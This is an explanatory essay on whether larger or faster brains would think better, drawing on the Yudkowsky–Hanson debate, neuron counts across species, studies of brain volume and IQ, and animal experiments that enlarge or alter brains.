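Whichever explanation is right, selection could enlarge the brain only if individuals with slightly larger brains left more descendants than their neighbours. Those neighbours had nearly the same inborn algorithms, so a little more hardware must have been a net advantage with the software of the time. That counts against the strict claim that better hardware needs better software, at least for small increases in our ancestors' brain size. It doesn't show that a large and sudden increase would also have helped.

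### Hot dogs and buns

Yudkowsky uses a meal to illustrate the second reason a brain might shrink, which is that extra neurons would supply hardly any extra thinking. Every meal needs one hot dog and one bun. Each bun takes one unit of effort to make. The first hot dog also takes one unit, but the second takes two, the third takes three, and so on. Nine hot dogs therefore take 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 units and nine buns take 9, so nine meals take 54 units.

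Now suppose that a magical factory makes buns with no effort from the cooks. They save 9 units, but the tenth hot dog would take 10, so they still can't make a tenth meal. If they had instead found a way to halve the effort that goes into hot dogs, and still had to spend effort on buns, they could have made twelve meals with the same 54 units.

The same could be true of a brain. Improving one part might reduce the resources the whole brain needs without letting it do much more thinking, because some other part scales badly and limits the total. Anyone who measured only the resources saved would greatly overestimate the improvement.

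The limit in this example is soft. With twice the effort, 108 units, the cooks can make thirteen meals even if the buns also take effort. Extra resources still increase output, but far less than proportionally. Under a hard limit, such as a factory that could never produce more than nine hot dogs, any effort beyond that point would be useless.

It therefore matters which part is scarce. For scientific research, Yudkowsky suggests looking at what people leave idle. A laboratory that closes overnight so that its staff can sleep has instruments to spare, so its progress must depend more on how fast the researchers think. But in astronomy and high-energy physics, people schedule the apparatus down to the minute. Yudkowsky writes that if astronomers thought twice as fast, they might just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Theoretical mathematicians need almost no apparatus, so a faster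 or better brain should help them most directly. The test is rough, because a laboratory may also close at night to save on wages, but it suggests that the same enhancement would help some fields much more than others.

Engelbart's group built tools for thinking and used them to build better tools, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Yet Hanson points out that the tools didn't make the group radically more productive, even at improving tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Yudkowsky argues that the gains were limited because struggling with the typewriter is only a small part of intellectual work, and Engelbart couldn't change the hidden processes by which a brain comes up with a good argument. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the book, gives a numerical example. A tool that makes one part of the work 50 per cent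 better improves the whole by 2.5 per cent if that part accounts for 5 per cent of performance, and by 25 per cent if it accounts for half.

Hanson argues that effective tools take thousands of small insights, which only a large community of builders and users can accumulate. If so, better brains would have helped Engelbart's team less than Yudkowsky supposes, because the team lacked other people's experience.

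### What the growth of the brain cannot show

As Yudkowsky himself says, we can't infer from the energy argument how intelligence would change if a brain gained neurons but kept the same software. The fossil record contains no hominid whose brain grew while its wiring otherwise stayed the same, so we can't separate the effect of size from that of any changes in the algorithms. We know that the benefits of brain growth were large enough to outweigh the extra energy it required, but not whether doubling the neurons alone would have doubled a hominid's ability or improved it by 5%.

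Larger brains may improve thinking, but selection for them also depends on whether better thinking leads to more descendants, and it may not always do so. John von Neumann, one of the ablest mathematicians of the twentieth century, had one child. The evolutionary record shows only the combined effect of brain size on thinking and of thinking on reproduction. If selection for larger brains weakens, extra neurons may have stopped improving thinking much, which would be bad news for amplification, but it may also be that better thinking no longer leads to more children, which would not.

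We also can't treat the fourfold increase as a ceiling. A baby's head has to fit through the mother's pelvis, which by itself could explain why no one has a head three times the normal size, even if such a head would be useful. Yudkowsky doubts that this limit was quite so tight, because some mothers have survived giving birth to people with unusually large heads, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. He takes this as a sign that selection for brain size hasn't been strong in recent evolutionary history. He also allows that our ancestors' brains may have come to use less energy without becoming less capable, just as the household's lighting can use less power once its rooms are bright enough.

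The hominid record refutes a pessimistic claim Yudkowsky had heard, that each further step in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power. If it were true, the path from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* might have needed a hundred times as much brain. It needed about four times as much, along with whatever improvements the algorithms underwent. This is encouraging for anyone who can improve both hardware and algorithms, but it provides little evidence about what improving only one would achieve.

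More hardware also increases the benefit of better software. Yudkowsky compares two companies that can each buy, for a million dollars, an innovation that makes all their processes 1 per cent better. The innovation is worth about $10 million to a company worth $1 billion, but only about $100,000 to a company worth $10 million, which would be foolish to buy it. Similarly, a better algorithm would hardly have helped hominids if their brains had been the size of a spider's. A mutation with half the advantage takes twice as long to spread through a population and has half the chance of spreading at all, so very weak hardware can prevent better software from evolving.

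Better algorithms could therefore have made larger brains worth having, and vice versa. Yudkowsky thinks this loop may have played a significant part in human evolution. The loop raises the possibility that more hardware alone could sometimes produce a change in kind. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite bricks. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become able to sustain a chain reaction somewhere between the 56th and 57th layers, although the last bricks were the same as the first. Adding computing power to an AI system that can already improve itself a little might have a similar effect. But Yudkowsky sees very little way to estimate how likely this is, and a human brain has nothing like the AI system's ability to use one improvement to make further ones.

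### More minds, larger or faster minds, and better minds

Prompted by his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky ranks the ways of increasing the world's thinking power. He puts better-designed minds first, larger minds and faster minds next, and more minds of the same kind last. He doesn't claim to know how size and speed compare, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he describes size as a kind of investment he knows relatively little about.

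Yudkowsky ranks the number of minds low because discoveries have to follow one another. Nobody could have invented the jet engine and the internal combustion engine at the same time. A faster mind can take more steps in sequence, while a crowd can mostly only take more steps in parallel. He thinks science made no more progress between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists, though he admits he is judging most fields from a great distance. Harder problems may also be part of the reason. He also cites Kasparov's chess victory over the World Team, but added a note that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' online discussions, which substantially weakens the case.

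He ranks design above size and speed because humans dominate the planet without having the fastest neurons. A chimpanzee has a quarter of a human's brain volume, but it doesn't do in four years what a human does in one. Both comparisons suggest that design matters a great deal, but they can't show how much, since humans also have language and a culture to learn from.

Hanson objected to nearly every part of this. Economists usually treat labour as a single quantity that combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training, and he thought a model that tracked only how fast researchers think would leave out most of what makes economies grow. He also said he didn't yet understand how the sizes of human and chimpanzee brains could show that improvements in mental design don't have diminishing returns. When Yudkowsky argued that the visible flaws in human reasoning prove there is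 room for a better design, Hanson answered that he can tell when a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He added that some of the flaws may result from thinking quickly and with few resources.

Hanson's main objection is that the quality of a mind depends mostly on content, meaning its enormous stock of particular knowledge and the computing resources to use it, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it depends mostly on architecture, the basic algorithms by which the mind learns. Hanson cites the AI researcher Doug Lenat, who built a program called Eurisko that revised its own rules of thumb. Lenat concluded that the chief obstacle was the program's lack of knowledge, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Hanson also observed that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. The growth of AI models since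 then has strengthened that point, and Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalised faster than the view he had defended implied.

The kind of software an enhanced human brain would need depends on which side of this disagreement is correct. If Hanson is right, it is mostly learned, and an enhanced child could get much of it from existing schools and libraries. If Yudkowsky is right, much of it is inborn, and nobody yet knows how to write it.

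The two also disagree about why people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Yudkowsky took this correlation as a sign that powerful improvements in architecture remain to be found. Hanson replied that it could come from a general resource in the brain's chemistry, or from able people tending to marry one another, and that there's little reason to think people with high IQs have any architectural feature that others lack. If a general resource is the explanation, people already differ considerably in ability because of their hardware, while running much the same inborn software. That would be evidence that better hardware doesn't need better software to improve ability. But Hanson offered this explanation only as a possibility, and the correlation between test scores can't confirm it by itself.

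### When the parts fit one another

A brain has many parts, though the argument so far has treated hardware as a single quantity. In a January 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that changing any part is dangerous because each is adapted to all the others as they are now. The visual cortex, for example, evolved in an environment that included the rest of the brain. Natural selection tested every part alongside the existing versions of its neighbours, and there was no selection pressure to make the parts easy to upgrade.

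His main example is Williams syndrome. Researchers discovered in 1993 that it comes from the loss of a tiny piece of one copy of chromosome 7 (Lenhoff 1997, in *Scientific American*). The missing piece can contain 15 or more genes. People with the syndrome have an average IQ of about 60 and great difficulty with spatial tasks, and many can never learn basic arithmetic. They are also talkative and extremely sociable, and as children they show little fear of strangers.

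Yudkowsky took his explanation from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's book *The Symbolic Species*. In Williams syndrome, the rear of the cerebral cortex is smaller than usual, but the frontal lobes are roughly normal in size. Deacon proposed that signals from the frontal lobes then dominate the weaker signals from elsewhere, so the person keeps attending to speech and to other people and gets a lot of practice at talking and socializing. In his account, an increase in the frontal cortex's relative size is enough to change a person's character.

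Yudkowsky argued that even if a larger frontal cortex made us human, enlarging it again would send stronger signals into a brain that isn't built to receive them. He expected the danger to accumulate, because a first change might work, but each later one would start from a brain further outside the range that evolution had tested. He cited psychosis as a sign that this range may be narrow, since it can apparently result from an imbalance in the brain's chemical messengers that is too subtle for researchers to identify with confidence.

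Williams syndrome supports this less firmly than it appears to, partly because there are other explanations besides Deacon's. *Williams Syndrome* (Bownds, 2007), summarising a magazine article by David Dobbs, describes an inactive pathway between the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. That pathway normally signals a dangerous or angry face. Its inactivity alone might lead a child to approach strangers, whatever the relative size of the frontal lobes. A reader of the 2009 essay suggested that people with the syndrome become good at conversation because it's the one skill they can practise, though this wouldn't explain their lack of fear. Another reader pointed out that their language is less remarkable than it sounds, since closer analysis finds errors of grammar and word formation.

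The syndrome also involves a missing group of genes and parts of the brain that fail to grow. Those genes may do other things besides setting the proportions of the cortex, so the syndrome doesn't tell us what enlarging part of the brain would do. It does show that the balance between brain regions can matter as well as total size, which is enough to rule out the simplest plan of enlarging whichever region seems most human.

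### Scaling everything at once

Hanson replied to the essay that an upgrade needn't disturb the balance. He thought it pretty obvious that the brain would still work if every part ran faster in the same proportion. He also thought adding neurons in the same proportion everywhere was a good bet, and that one could then search for better relative sizes. He saw no evolutionary reason to expect such changes to fail, because evolution had been limited in how fast it could make neurons run and how many it could support.

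Hanson's proposal answers Yudkowsky's objection because parts that all grow or speed up together keep their relations to one another, though their relation to the outside world changes. One reader replied that a brain has no central clock and judges time by the firing of its neurons. It learns that one event follows another by associating things that happen within a certain interval, so if everything inside it ran ten times faster, the same two events would seem ten times further apart. The brain might adapt, but it would need to. Another reader noted that the proposal seemed to suit an emulation better than a living brain, whose neurons nobody knows how to speed up in this way. Uniform scaling is therefore a good answer to the claim that brains can't be improved even in principle, but it is little help in predicting what a surgeon or a geneticist could do.

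Other readers thought the essay underestimated how well brains cope with change. One argued that evolution favours modular bodies because they are easier to modify, which is why surgeons can transplant kidneys. But a kidney has a few large connections to the rest of the body and does much the same job in anyone, whereas a region of cortex exchanges signals with many others along pathways shaped by that person's experience.

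Another reader cited the biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who regards robustness as a fundamental property of living systems. The reader noted that a system that resists damage will also tend to resist deliberate attempts to change its usual state, so a robust brain might cancel out an enhancement.

The most promising of these replies relied on plasticity. People sometimes recover abilities after severe brain damage, and the brain can reuse a disused region for other functions. A person might therefore receive a slightly larger frontal cortex, spend a few years learning to use it, and then receive another small addition. But recovery from an injury usually means returning towards normal, so it doesn't guarantee that a brain will make good use of tissue it never had.

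Yudkowsky's later paper contains some evidence that the safe range is wider than his essay suggests. He observes that a brain 25 per cent larger than average lies within existing human variation. People with such brains don't become superintelligent or routinely go mad. But their brains reached that size during development, when neurons were still forming their connections and each growing region could adjust to the others. Evolution enlarged the brain even more slowly. A fourfold increase over five million years, at 25 years to a generation, averages about 0.0007 per cent per generation, slow enough for selection to retune every other part along the way. An engineer seeking a similar increase in one generation would have to rely on development for that retuning, and in an adult most development is already over.

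## Do bigger brains think better?

Researchers can't separate the effect of a brain's size from that of its wiring using fossils, but they can come closer with living brains. They have counted neurons across species, compared people whose brains differ in volume, and altered the brains of fish, mice and monkeys.

### Counting neurons

Researchers long used brain size as a proxy for the number of neurons because nobody had a quick way to count them. In 2005 the Brazilian neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a faster method. They dissolve the brain with detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, producing an even mixture. They then count the nuclei in a few drops under a microscope and multiply to estimate the total. A stain that sticks only to neurons shows what share of the nuclei came from them. The human average, based on the brains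 of four men, was 86 billion neurons.

The number of neurons in a gram of brain varies widely between animals. When one rodent has ten times as many neurons as another, its brain is about 35 times heavier, because the neurons also get bigger. A primate brain with ten times the neurons is only about 11 times heavier. A rodent brain with a human's 86 billion neurons would weigh roughly 35 kilograms.

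| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla (estimated) | 0.5 kg | 30 billion | 9 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Capybara | 76 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
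| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

The mammal figures come from Herculano-Houzel's group. The bird figures come from *Birds Have Primate-Like Numbers of Neurons in the Forebrain* (Olkowicz and colleagues, 2016). For birds, the last column covers the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the cortex in mammals.

The elephant's brain is bigger than ours, which is a problem for the idea that bigger brains are cleverer. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that it has three times as many neurons as a human brain, but that 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as ours but has about a third as many neurons, so humans have the advantage if cortical neurons are what count. Evidence from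 brain damage gives an independent reason to focus on the cortex, which a sceptic might otherwise suspect was chosen because it puts humans first. Damage to the cerebellum mostly makes people clumsy, while damage to the cortex can take away language or planning.

An older way to account for the elephant's larger brain was to compare brain size with body size, on the theory that a large body needs a lot of brain just to run it. By that measure, humans have brains about seven times as large as expected for a mammal their size. But *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that the measure ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, even though gorillas have greater cognitive ability.

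Whales are harder to explain away. Mortensen and colleagues reported in 2014 that the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, contains about 37 billion neurons, roughly twice the human number. They counted cells in thin slices instead of dissolving the tissue. Herculano-Houzel had predicted far fewer for whales, by extending the pattern she found in their hoofed relatives on land. If the higher count is right, an animal can have twice our cortical neurons without building anything we'd recognise as a civilisation. (An animal with flippers, living in the sea, would struggle to build one however clever it was.)

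Birds show how misleading brain size can be. MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Self-Control*, tested 567 animals from 36 species on two simple problems. In one, the animal had to reach food in a clear tube through the open end instead of pushing at the front. Total brain volume predicted the scores better than brain size relative to the body. Kabadayi and colleagues then gave the tube test to ravens, whose brains are less than a twentieth the size of a chimpanzee's, and they succeeded as reliably as chimpanzees. The raven's tightly packed neurons only partly explain this, because a chimpanzee still has several times as many in its cortex. The test is also too easy to rank the two species, since both pass nearly every time.

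### A scaled-up primate brain

Herculano-Houzel's best-known conclusion is that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. It has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's, and it weighs what a primate brain with that many neurons should weigh. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, also from her group, adds that the cortex contains a normal share of the brain's neurons for a primate. On her account, our ancestors escaped an energy limit that still constrains other apes, perhaps by cooking, which gets more calories out of the same food. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, a review of brain development, suggests that our superior abilities may simply reflect our larger number of neurons.

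The neuron counts remove one possible reason for thinking that humans differ from apes mainly in their inborn algorithms. An unusual brain plan would have been a good reason to suspect unusual software, but the counts give no sign of one. We can learn little more about this view from them, because they are made from a soup of nuclei, which preserves nothing of how the neurons were connected and so nothing of the algorithms they ran.

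Researchers disagree about whether the enlargement was even. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an old estimate that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30 per cent of the human neocortex and 17 per cent of a chimpanzee's. Herculano-Houzel's group has since counted neurons there and found that the region holds about 8 per cent of the cortex's neurons in both humans and other primates. The results differ partly because researchers draw the region's boundary in different places.

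The species comparison is therefore consistent with both explanations. Three times as many neurons may have been enough to make language possible, with culture accounting for the rest of the difference. Or the extra neurons may have helped only because the wiring improved at the same time, as Yudkowsky supposes.

### People with larger brains

Comparisons within our own species avoid much of this trouble, because people share nearly all their inborn machinery. The first study to use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), in 1991, scanned 40 students and found a strong correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ (0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one). Studies with larger samples have found weaker correlations. A 2015 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Jakob Pietschnig pooled results from more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Selective publication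 explains part of the earlier excess, since the correlation averaged 0.30 in published reports and 0.17 in unpublished results.

Pooling studies involves many choices, such as whether to include patients and whether to correct for poor tests. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) analysed data on more than 26,000 people in 432 defensible ways. The estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, but three-quarters were no higher than 0.26, and the overall figure was again 0.24.

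Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoided the problem of missing results by committing to an analysis in advance and running it on a single large sample, 13,608 British adults over 40. After adjusting for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and intelligence test scores. The test was crude, with 13 questions to answer in two minutes, and people who took it twice often got rather different scores. Correcting for that noise raises the correlation to about 0.25. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with about two more IQ points and 0.4 more years of schooling.

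A correlation of 0.24 means that a person whose brain is one SD larger than average will, on average, score 0.24 SDs higher. With 15 points to the SD, that is

0.24 × 15 = 3.6 IQ points.

Even if the link between brain volume and IQ were entirely causal, we could expect a gain of at most 3.6 IQ points from adding one standard deviation of volume, which is roughly a tenth of the average brain. An extra year of school may raise IQ by as much.

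Brain volume is also a poor predictor of any one person's IQ. Among people with the same brain volume, the standard deviation of IQ would still be about 14.6 points, compared with 15 in the general population.

### Do larger brains cause higher scores?

Richer parents might give their children both better food, which helps the brain grow, and better schools. Brain volume and test scores would then rise together even if volume had no effect on scores. Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, because they grow up in the same home.

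An early study, *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability*, compared 36 pairs of siblings and found no link between brain size and cognitive ability. But a study with so few pairs would usually miss a correlation of about 0.2. In *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) studied brain scans of 1,022 people and found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correcting for noise. In a second sample of 2,698 people, they used head circumference instead and found a correlation of 0.19.

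The sibling result also rules out a less obvious explanation, that the two traits go together only because clever people tended to marry people with large heads. Their descendants would inherit genes for both, which would link the traits across the population even if neither affected the other. But it would not link them among siblings, because chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child receives. A child who gets a gene for a larger brain is therefore no more likely to get an unrelated gene for a higher IQ.

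It might still be that thinking enlarges the brain, so researchers test the direction of causation by looking at genetic variants one at a time. If brain size affects intelligence, any variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence a little. But a variant that raises intelligence needn't enlarge the brain, because it could work in some other way, such as by tuning the connections between neurons. Lee and Morris (2025) describe data that fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume shifted IQ in the same direction. Of the 243 variants most clearly linked to IQ, only 151 (62 per cent) shifted brain volume in the same direction, which is not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

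The pattern weakens as larger studies add more genetic variants, and Lee and Morris suspect that total brain volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, another genetic study, found that intelligence and the surface area of the cortex affect each other, with the effect of intelligence on area being, if anything, larger. It found no sign that a thicker cortex raised intelligence. A modest causal effect of brain size on intelligence now seems more likely than not, but a treatment that increased only volume, and not whatever volume is a proxy for, might not raise intelligence.

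### Why the line can't be extended to a doubled brain

If each additional SD of brain volume kept adding 3.6 IQ points, doubling an average person's brain volume, an increase of about ten SDs, would raise their IQ by 36 points to 136. About one person in 120 already has an IQ at least that high.

The calculation looks less sensible when applied to smaller brains. A chimpanzee's brain is a little under a third the size of ours, or about seven SDs below the human average, which would give the chimpanzee an IQ of about 75. People with an IQ of 75 can talk, and many hold jobs and raise families. The slope of a line drawn through healthy human adults therefore doesn't capture the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Either size matters much more over large differences than over small ones, or something other than size explains most of the gap, and we can't tell which from the line.

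Bigger brains don't always think better within our species either. In the sample that Nave and colleagues studied, men's brains were much larger than women's, by about 1.5 times the standard deviation within either sex. If the relationship between brain size and IQ held across the sexes, men would score more than five IQ points higher, but the sexes scored nearly the same on every test. Women tend to have a thicker cortex, and Nave and colleagues suggest that differences of this sort make up for their smaller brain volume. If so, the way a brain uses its space can cancel a size advantage larger than most proposed enhancements could produce.

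The link also seemed to weaken or disappear among people with the very largest and smallest brains, although there weren't many of them. Nobody in any of these studies had a brain anywhere near twice the average size. A brain that big would have problems with wiring and with fitting inside a skull that a brain a tenth larger would hardly have, but it might also cross some threshold that no human brain has reached. The studies of human brain volume are good evidence about small enlargements, but they provide almost no evidence for or against the benefits of doubling a brain.

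### Breeding fish for larger brains

Breeding animals for brain size is the direct way to find out what a bigger brain does. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred some lines of guppies from parents with large brains for their bodies and others from parents with small ones. After two generations, brain size differed between the lines by about 9 per cent. The researchers then trained the fish to find food by telling groups of two symbols from groups of four, and large-brained females learned this better than small-brained females.

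The large-brained lines of fish had smaller guts, by about 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and about a fifth fewer young in their first brood. Large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. We would expect these trade-offs if brain tissue competes with the rest of the body for energy.

Later experiments found mixed benefits. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) reported that large-brained males learned their way through a maze to a female faster. In streams stocked with predators, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no difference to males' survival. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation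 on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and found that brain size did not predict how they learned.

The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed whether the original test showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. A more important weakness for amplification is that the experiments compare guppies bred for large brains with guppies bred for small ones, not with ordinary guppies, so some of the difference may be harm done by shrinking the brain. Breeding also selects for any genes that enlarge the brain, including any that make a fish bolder or hungrier.

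Even so, the guppy experiment is the closest we have to a test of whether better hardware needs better software first. New algorithms had little time to evolve in a few generations, yet modestly larger brains still seem to have helped with some tasks. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the idea that brains and guts compete for energy, was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and wanted to see the experiment tried in mammals such as mice (National Geographic, *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*).

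### Mice and monkeys with human parts

With mammals, researchers have mostly taken a different approach and given the animals something human. In *Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells enhances synaptic plasticity and learning*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2013) injected newborn mice with human cells that develop into glia, the brain cells that aren't neurons. The human cells spread through the forebrain as the mice grew up. One kind of glia, the astrocyte, helps to regulate the connections between neurons, and human astrocytes are larger and more elaborate than a mouse's.

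The mice with human glia learned faster as adults. They were quicker to associate a sound with a shock, remember where an escape hole was, and notice that an object had moved. The connections between their neurons also strengthened more readily. Mice that received glia from other mice did not improve, so the benefit came from the cells being human, not from the injection. A practical drawback is that the mice needed defective immune systems, or they would have rejected the graft. The experiment shows that changing the hardware can improve learning even when the neurons, and presumably the inborn algorithms, are still those of a mouse.

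In *Human-Specific ARHGAP11B Increases Size and Folding of Primate Neocortex*, Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020) gave marmosets, small monkeys with a nearly smooth cortex, a gene that only humans have. The gene makes the cells that produce neurons multiply for longer. In the fetuses with the gene, the cortex grew larger, began to fold, and had more neurons in the upper layers, which connect different parts of the cortex. The researchers removed the fetuses about seven weeks before birth because they thought it would be unethical to let the animals be born with unpredictable changes to their minds. Nobody therefore knows whether these marmosets would have been cleverer, or what disadvantages the larger cortex would have had.

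Xing, Kubik-Zahorodna and colleagues found in 2021 that mice carrying the same gene kept their larger cortex into adulthood, had more flexible memories and were less anxious. The lower anxiety suggests that a gene for a larger cortex may also change temperament, and mice may do better on a memory test just because they are calmer.

*Transgenic Rhesus Monkeys Carrying the Human MCPH1 Gene Copies Show Human-Like Neoteny of Brain Development* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in China in which rhesus macaques were given extra copies of the human version of MCPH1, a gene whose failure in people causes abnormally small brains. The monkeys' brains took longer to mature, as human brains do, but ended up no larger than normal. The monkeys did better than ordinary macaques, and responded faster, on a test that required remembering a picture for a short time and then picking it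 out. This is the only one of the monkey experiments that tested thinking, and its evidence is weak because only five of the eleven monkeys born with the gene took the test, so one or two bright animals could account for the result. Maturing more slowly may itself be a disadvantage, because the young animal depends on its mother for longer.

Some newer experiments separate size from wiring more clearly. In *A Human-Specific Modifier of Cortical Connectivity and Circuit Function* (2021), Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues gave mice a human gene, SRGAP2C, that leads neurons in the cortex to receive more connections from one another. These mice were better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers. Liu, Mosti and colleagues reported in 2025 that swapping in the human version of a short stretch of DNA that controls a gene made mouse brains about 6.5 per cent larger. They studied the cortex's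 growth and the activity of its regions, but left open whether the mice could think better.

All of these experiments make an animal slightly more like us by giving it a gene or cell type that every healthy human already has. Mice given human astrocytes, for example, learn faster than other mice. The results are encouraging evidence that brains can absorb such changes, which Yudkowsky's argument about mutually adapted parts had put in doubt. But they don't show which change would do for a human what these did for a mouse.

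### Imagining a far larger brain

Claims about brains many times the size of ours are only speculation. In the most detailed example, *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram asks what a brain might do with 100 trillion neurons, about a thousand times as many as we have. His figures are rough. He credits cats with about 100 million neurons, but a cat's cortex alone has more than twice that.

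Wolfram starts from the idea that many processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. For example, a simple rule can produce each row of black and white squares from the row before. For some of these rules, nobody has found a quicker way to get the millionth row than working out every row before it. Other processes have shortcuts. An astronomer can predict an eclipse in the next century without following the Moon through every hour until then. Wolfram thinks that brains rely on finding such shortcuts and store them as concepts.

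On this view, a bigger brain could hold more shortcuts at once. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words each. A larger brain might manage millions, which would let it use one word where we need a phrase, though it would take longer to learn them all. More working memory would allow more deeply nested sentences, and perhaps more comfort with operations on operations, which most programmers take months or years to get used to. The larger brain might be able to fly a four-rotor drone without the electronics that do most of the balancing for human pilots. It might also know enough fields well enough to spot analogies that no specialist can see. Wolfram expects it to decide more slowly because it would have more to process.

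Wolfram doesn't expect a bigger brain to escape computational irreducibility. However many shortcuts a brain can hold, there will always be processes that have none, and a mind that wants to know their outcome has to run every step. That follows if irreducibility is as common as Wolfram believes, which is a large assumption. The owner of a bigger brain would probably hand those steps to a computer, as we do. Wolfram has weaker support for his guess that particular subjects are beyond any brain. His example is combinators, a notation for computation so bare that even addition turns into a string of symbols with no familiar meaning. His evidence is that nearly everyone finds them impenetrable, but we would see the same thing if understanding them took a brain only slightly better than ours.

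## What limits come from being built of neurons?

A brain with Wolfram's 100 trillion neurons would have to feed them, cool them and carry signals from one side to the other. Because neurons are living cells that signal by moving charged atoms across their membranes, some of these jobs are hard for a brain of any size, and others get harder as the brain grows.

### Firing rate and noise

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a pulse of voltage that lasts about a thousandth of a second, and then needs a moment to recover. Few neurons can sustain more than a few hundred spikes a second, while a processor's clock ticks billions of times a second. Neurons in the cortex average only a few spikes a second, largely because spikes use a lot of energy. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that each spike carries about 2 bits, so a typical cortical neuron transmits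 roughly 10 bits a second.

Neurons are also noisy. The channels in their membranes open and close partly at random, and a spike that reaches a synapse (the junction between two neurons) often fails to pass anything on. Zheng and Meister find little sign that the brain has to average over many unreliable neurons, which is a common explanation for why it has billions of them. One fibre of the optic nerve can mark the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond, and one neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as well as the whole monkey can. The brain doesn't seem to have many spare neurons either, since the retina covers each point of the visual field with just one neuron of each type.

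Noise limits how small a neuron's parts can get. Faisal, White and Laughlin calculated in 2005 that an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's spikes, would become useless if it were less than about a tenth of a micrometre across, because a single ion channel opening by chance could set off a spike. The thinnest axons in real brains are already about that size, so making them thinner would not make room for many more.

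### Conduction speed and wiring

Signals travel at about 1 metre a second in the thinnest axons and about 100 in the thickest. Many axons have an insulating layer of fat, called myelin, and in these the speed rises roughly in proportion to the axon's thickness.

An insulated axon that carries signals at 7 metres a second would take 20 milliseconds to carry one across a brain 14 centimetres wide, so a signal could make 25 round trips a second between regions on opposite sides. If the brain doubled in width and the axon stayed the same thickness, each crossing would take 40 milliseconds, allowing only 12 or 13 round trips a second. Doubling the axon's thickness would bring the crossing back to 20 milliseconds, but the axon would fill eight times its original space because it would be twice as long with four times the cross-section.

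The number of axons grows too. A brain twice as wide has eight times the volume and room for about eight times as many neurons. If each neuron keeps the same number of long-distance connections, the brain needs eight times as many long axons, each twice as long. Even without thickening, these axons fill sixteen times the space in a brain eight times as large, so their share of the volume doubles. With thickening, they would need 64 times the space, which is more than the brain has.

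Real brains follow a similar pattern. White matter consists mostly of insulated axons, while grey matter contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. Zhang and Sejnowski reported in 2000 that across mammals, the volume of white matter in the cortex grows as the volume of grey matter raised to the power 1.23. Eight times as much grey matter therefore comes with about thirteen times as much white matter. White matter fills around two-fifths of the human cerebrum. On this trend, it would fill just over half of a cerebrum with eight times as much grey matter as ours.

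Larger brains partly compensate for the delay. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes how brain rhythms keep similar frequencies across mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume. The neuroscientists Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer attribute this to a small number of thick, fast axons between distant regions. A brain can support a few of these axons, but not a whole cortex wired with them. Buzsáki has also suggested that muscles set the timing. Muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals, so commands have to reach the muscles within a similar window whatever the brain's size. If that's right, a brain whose internal delays doubled might control its body worse.

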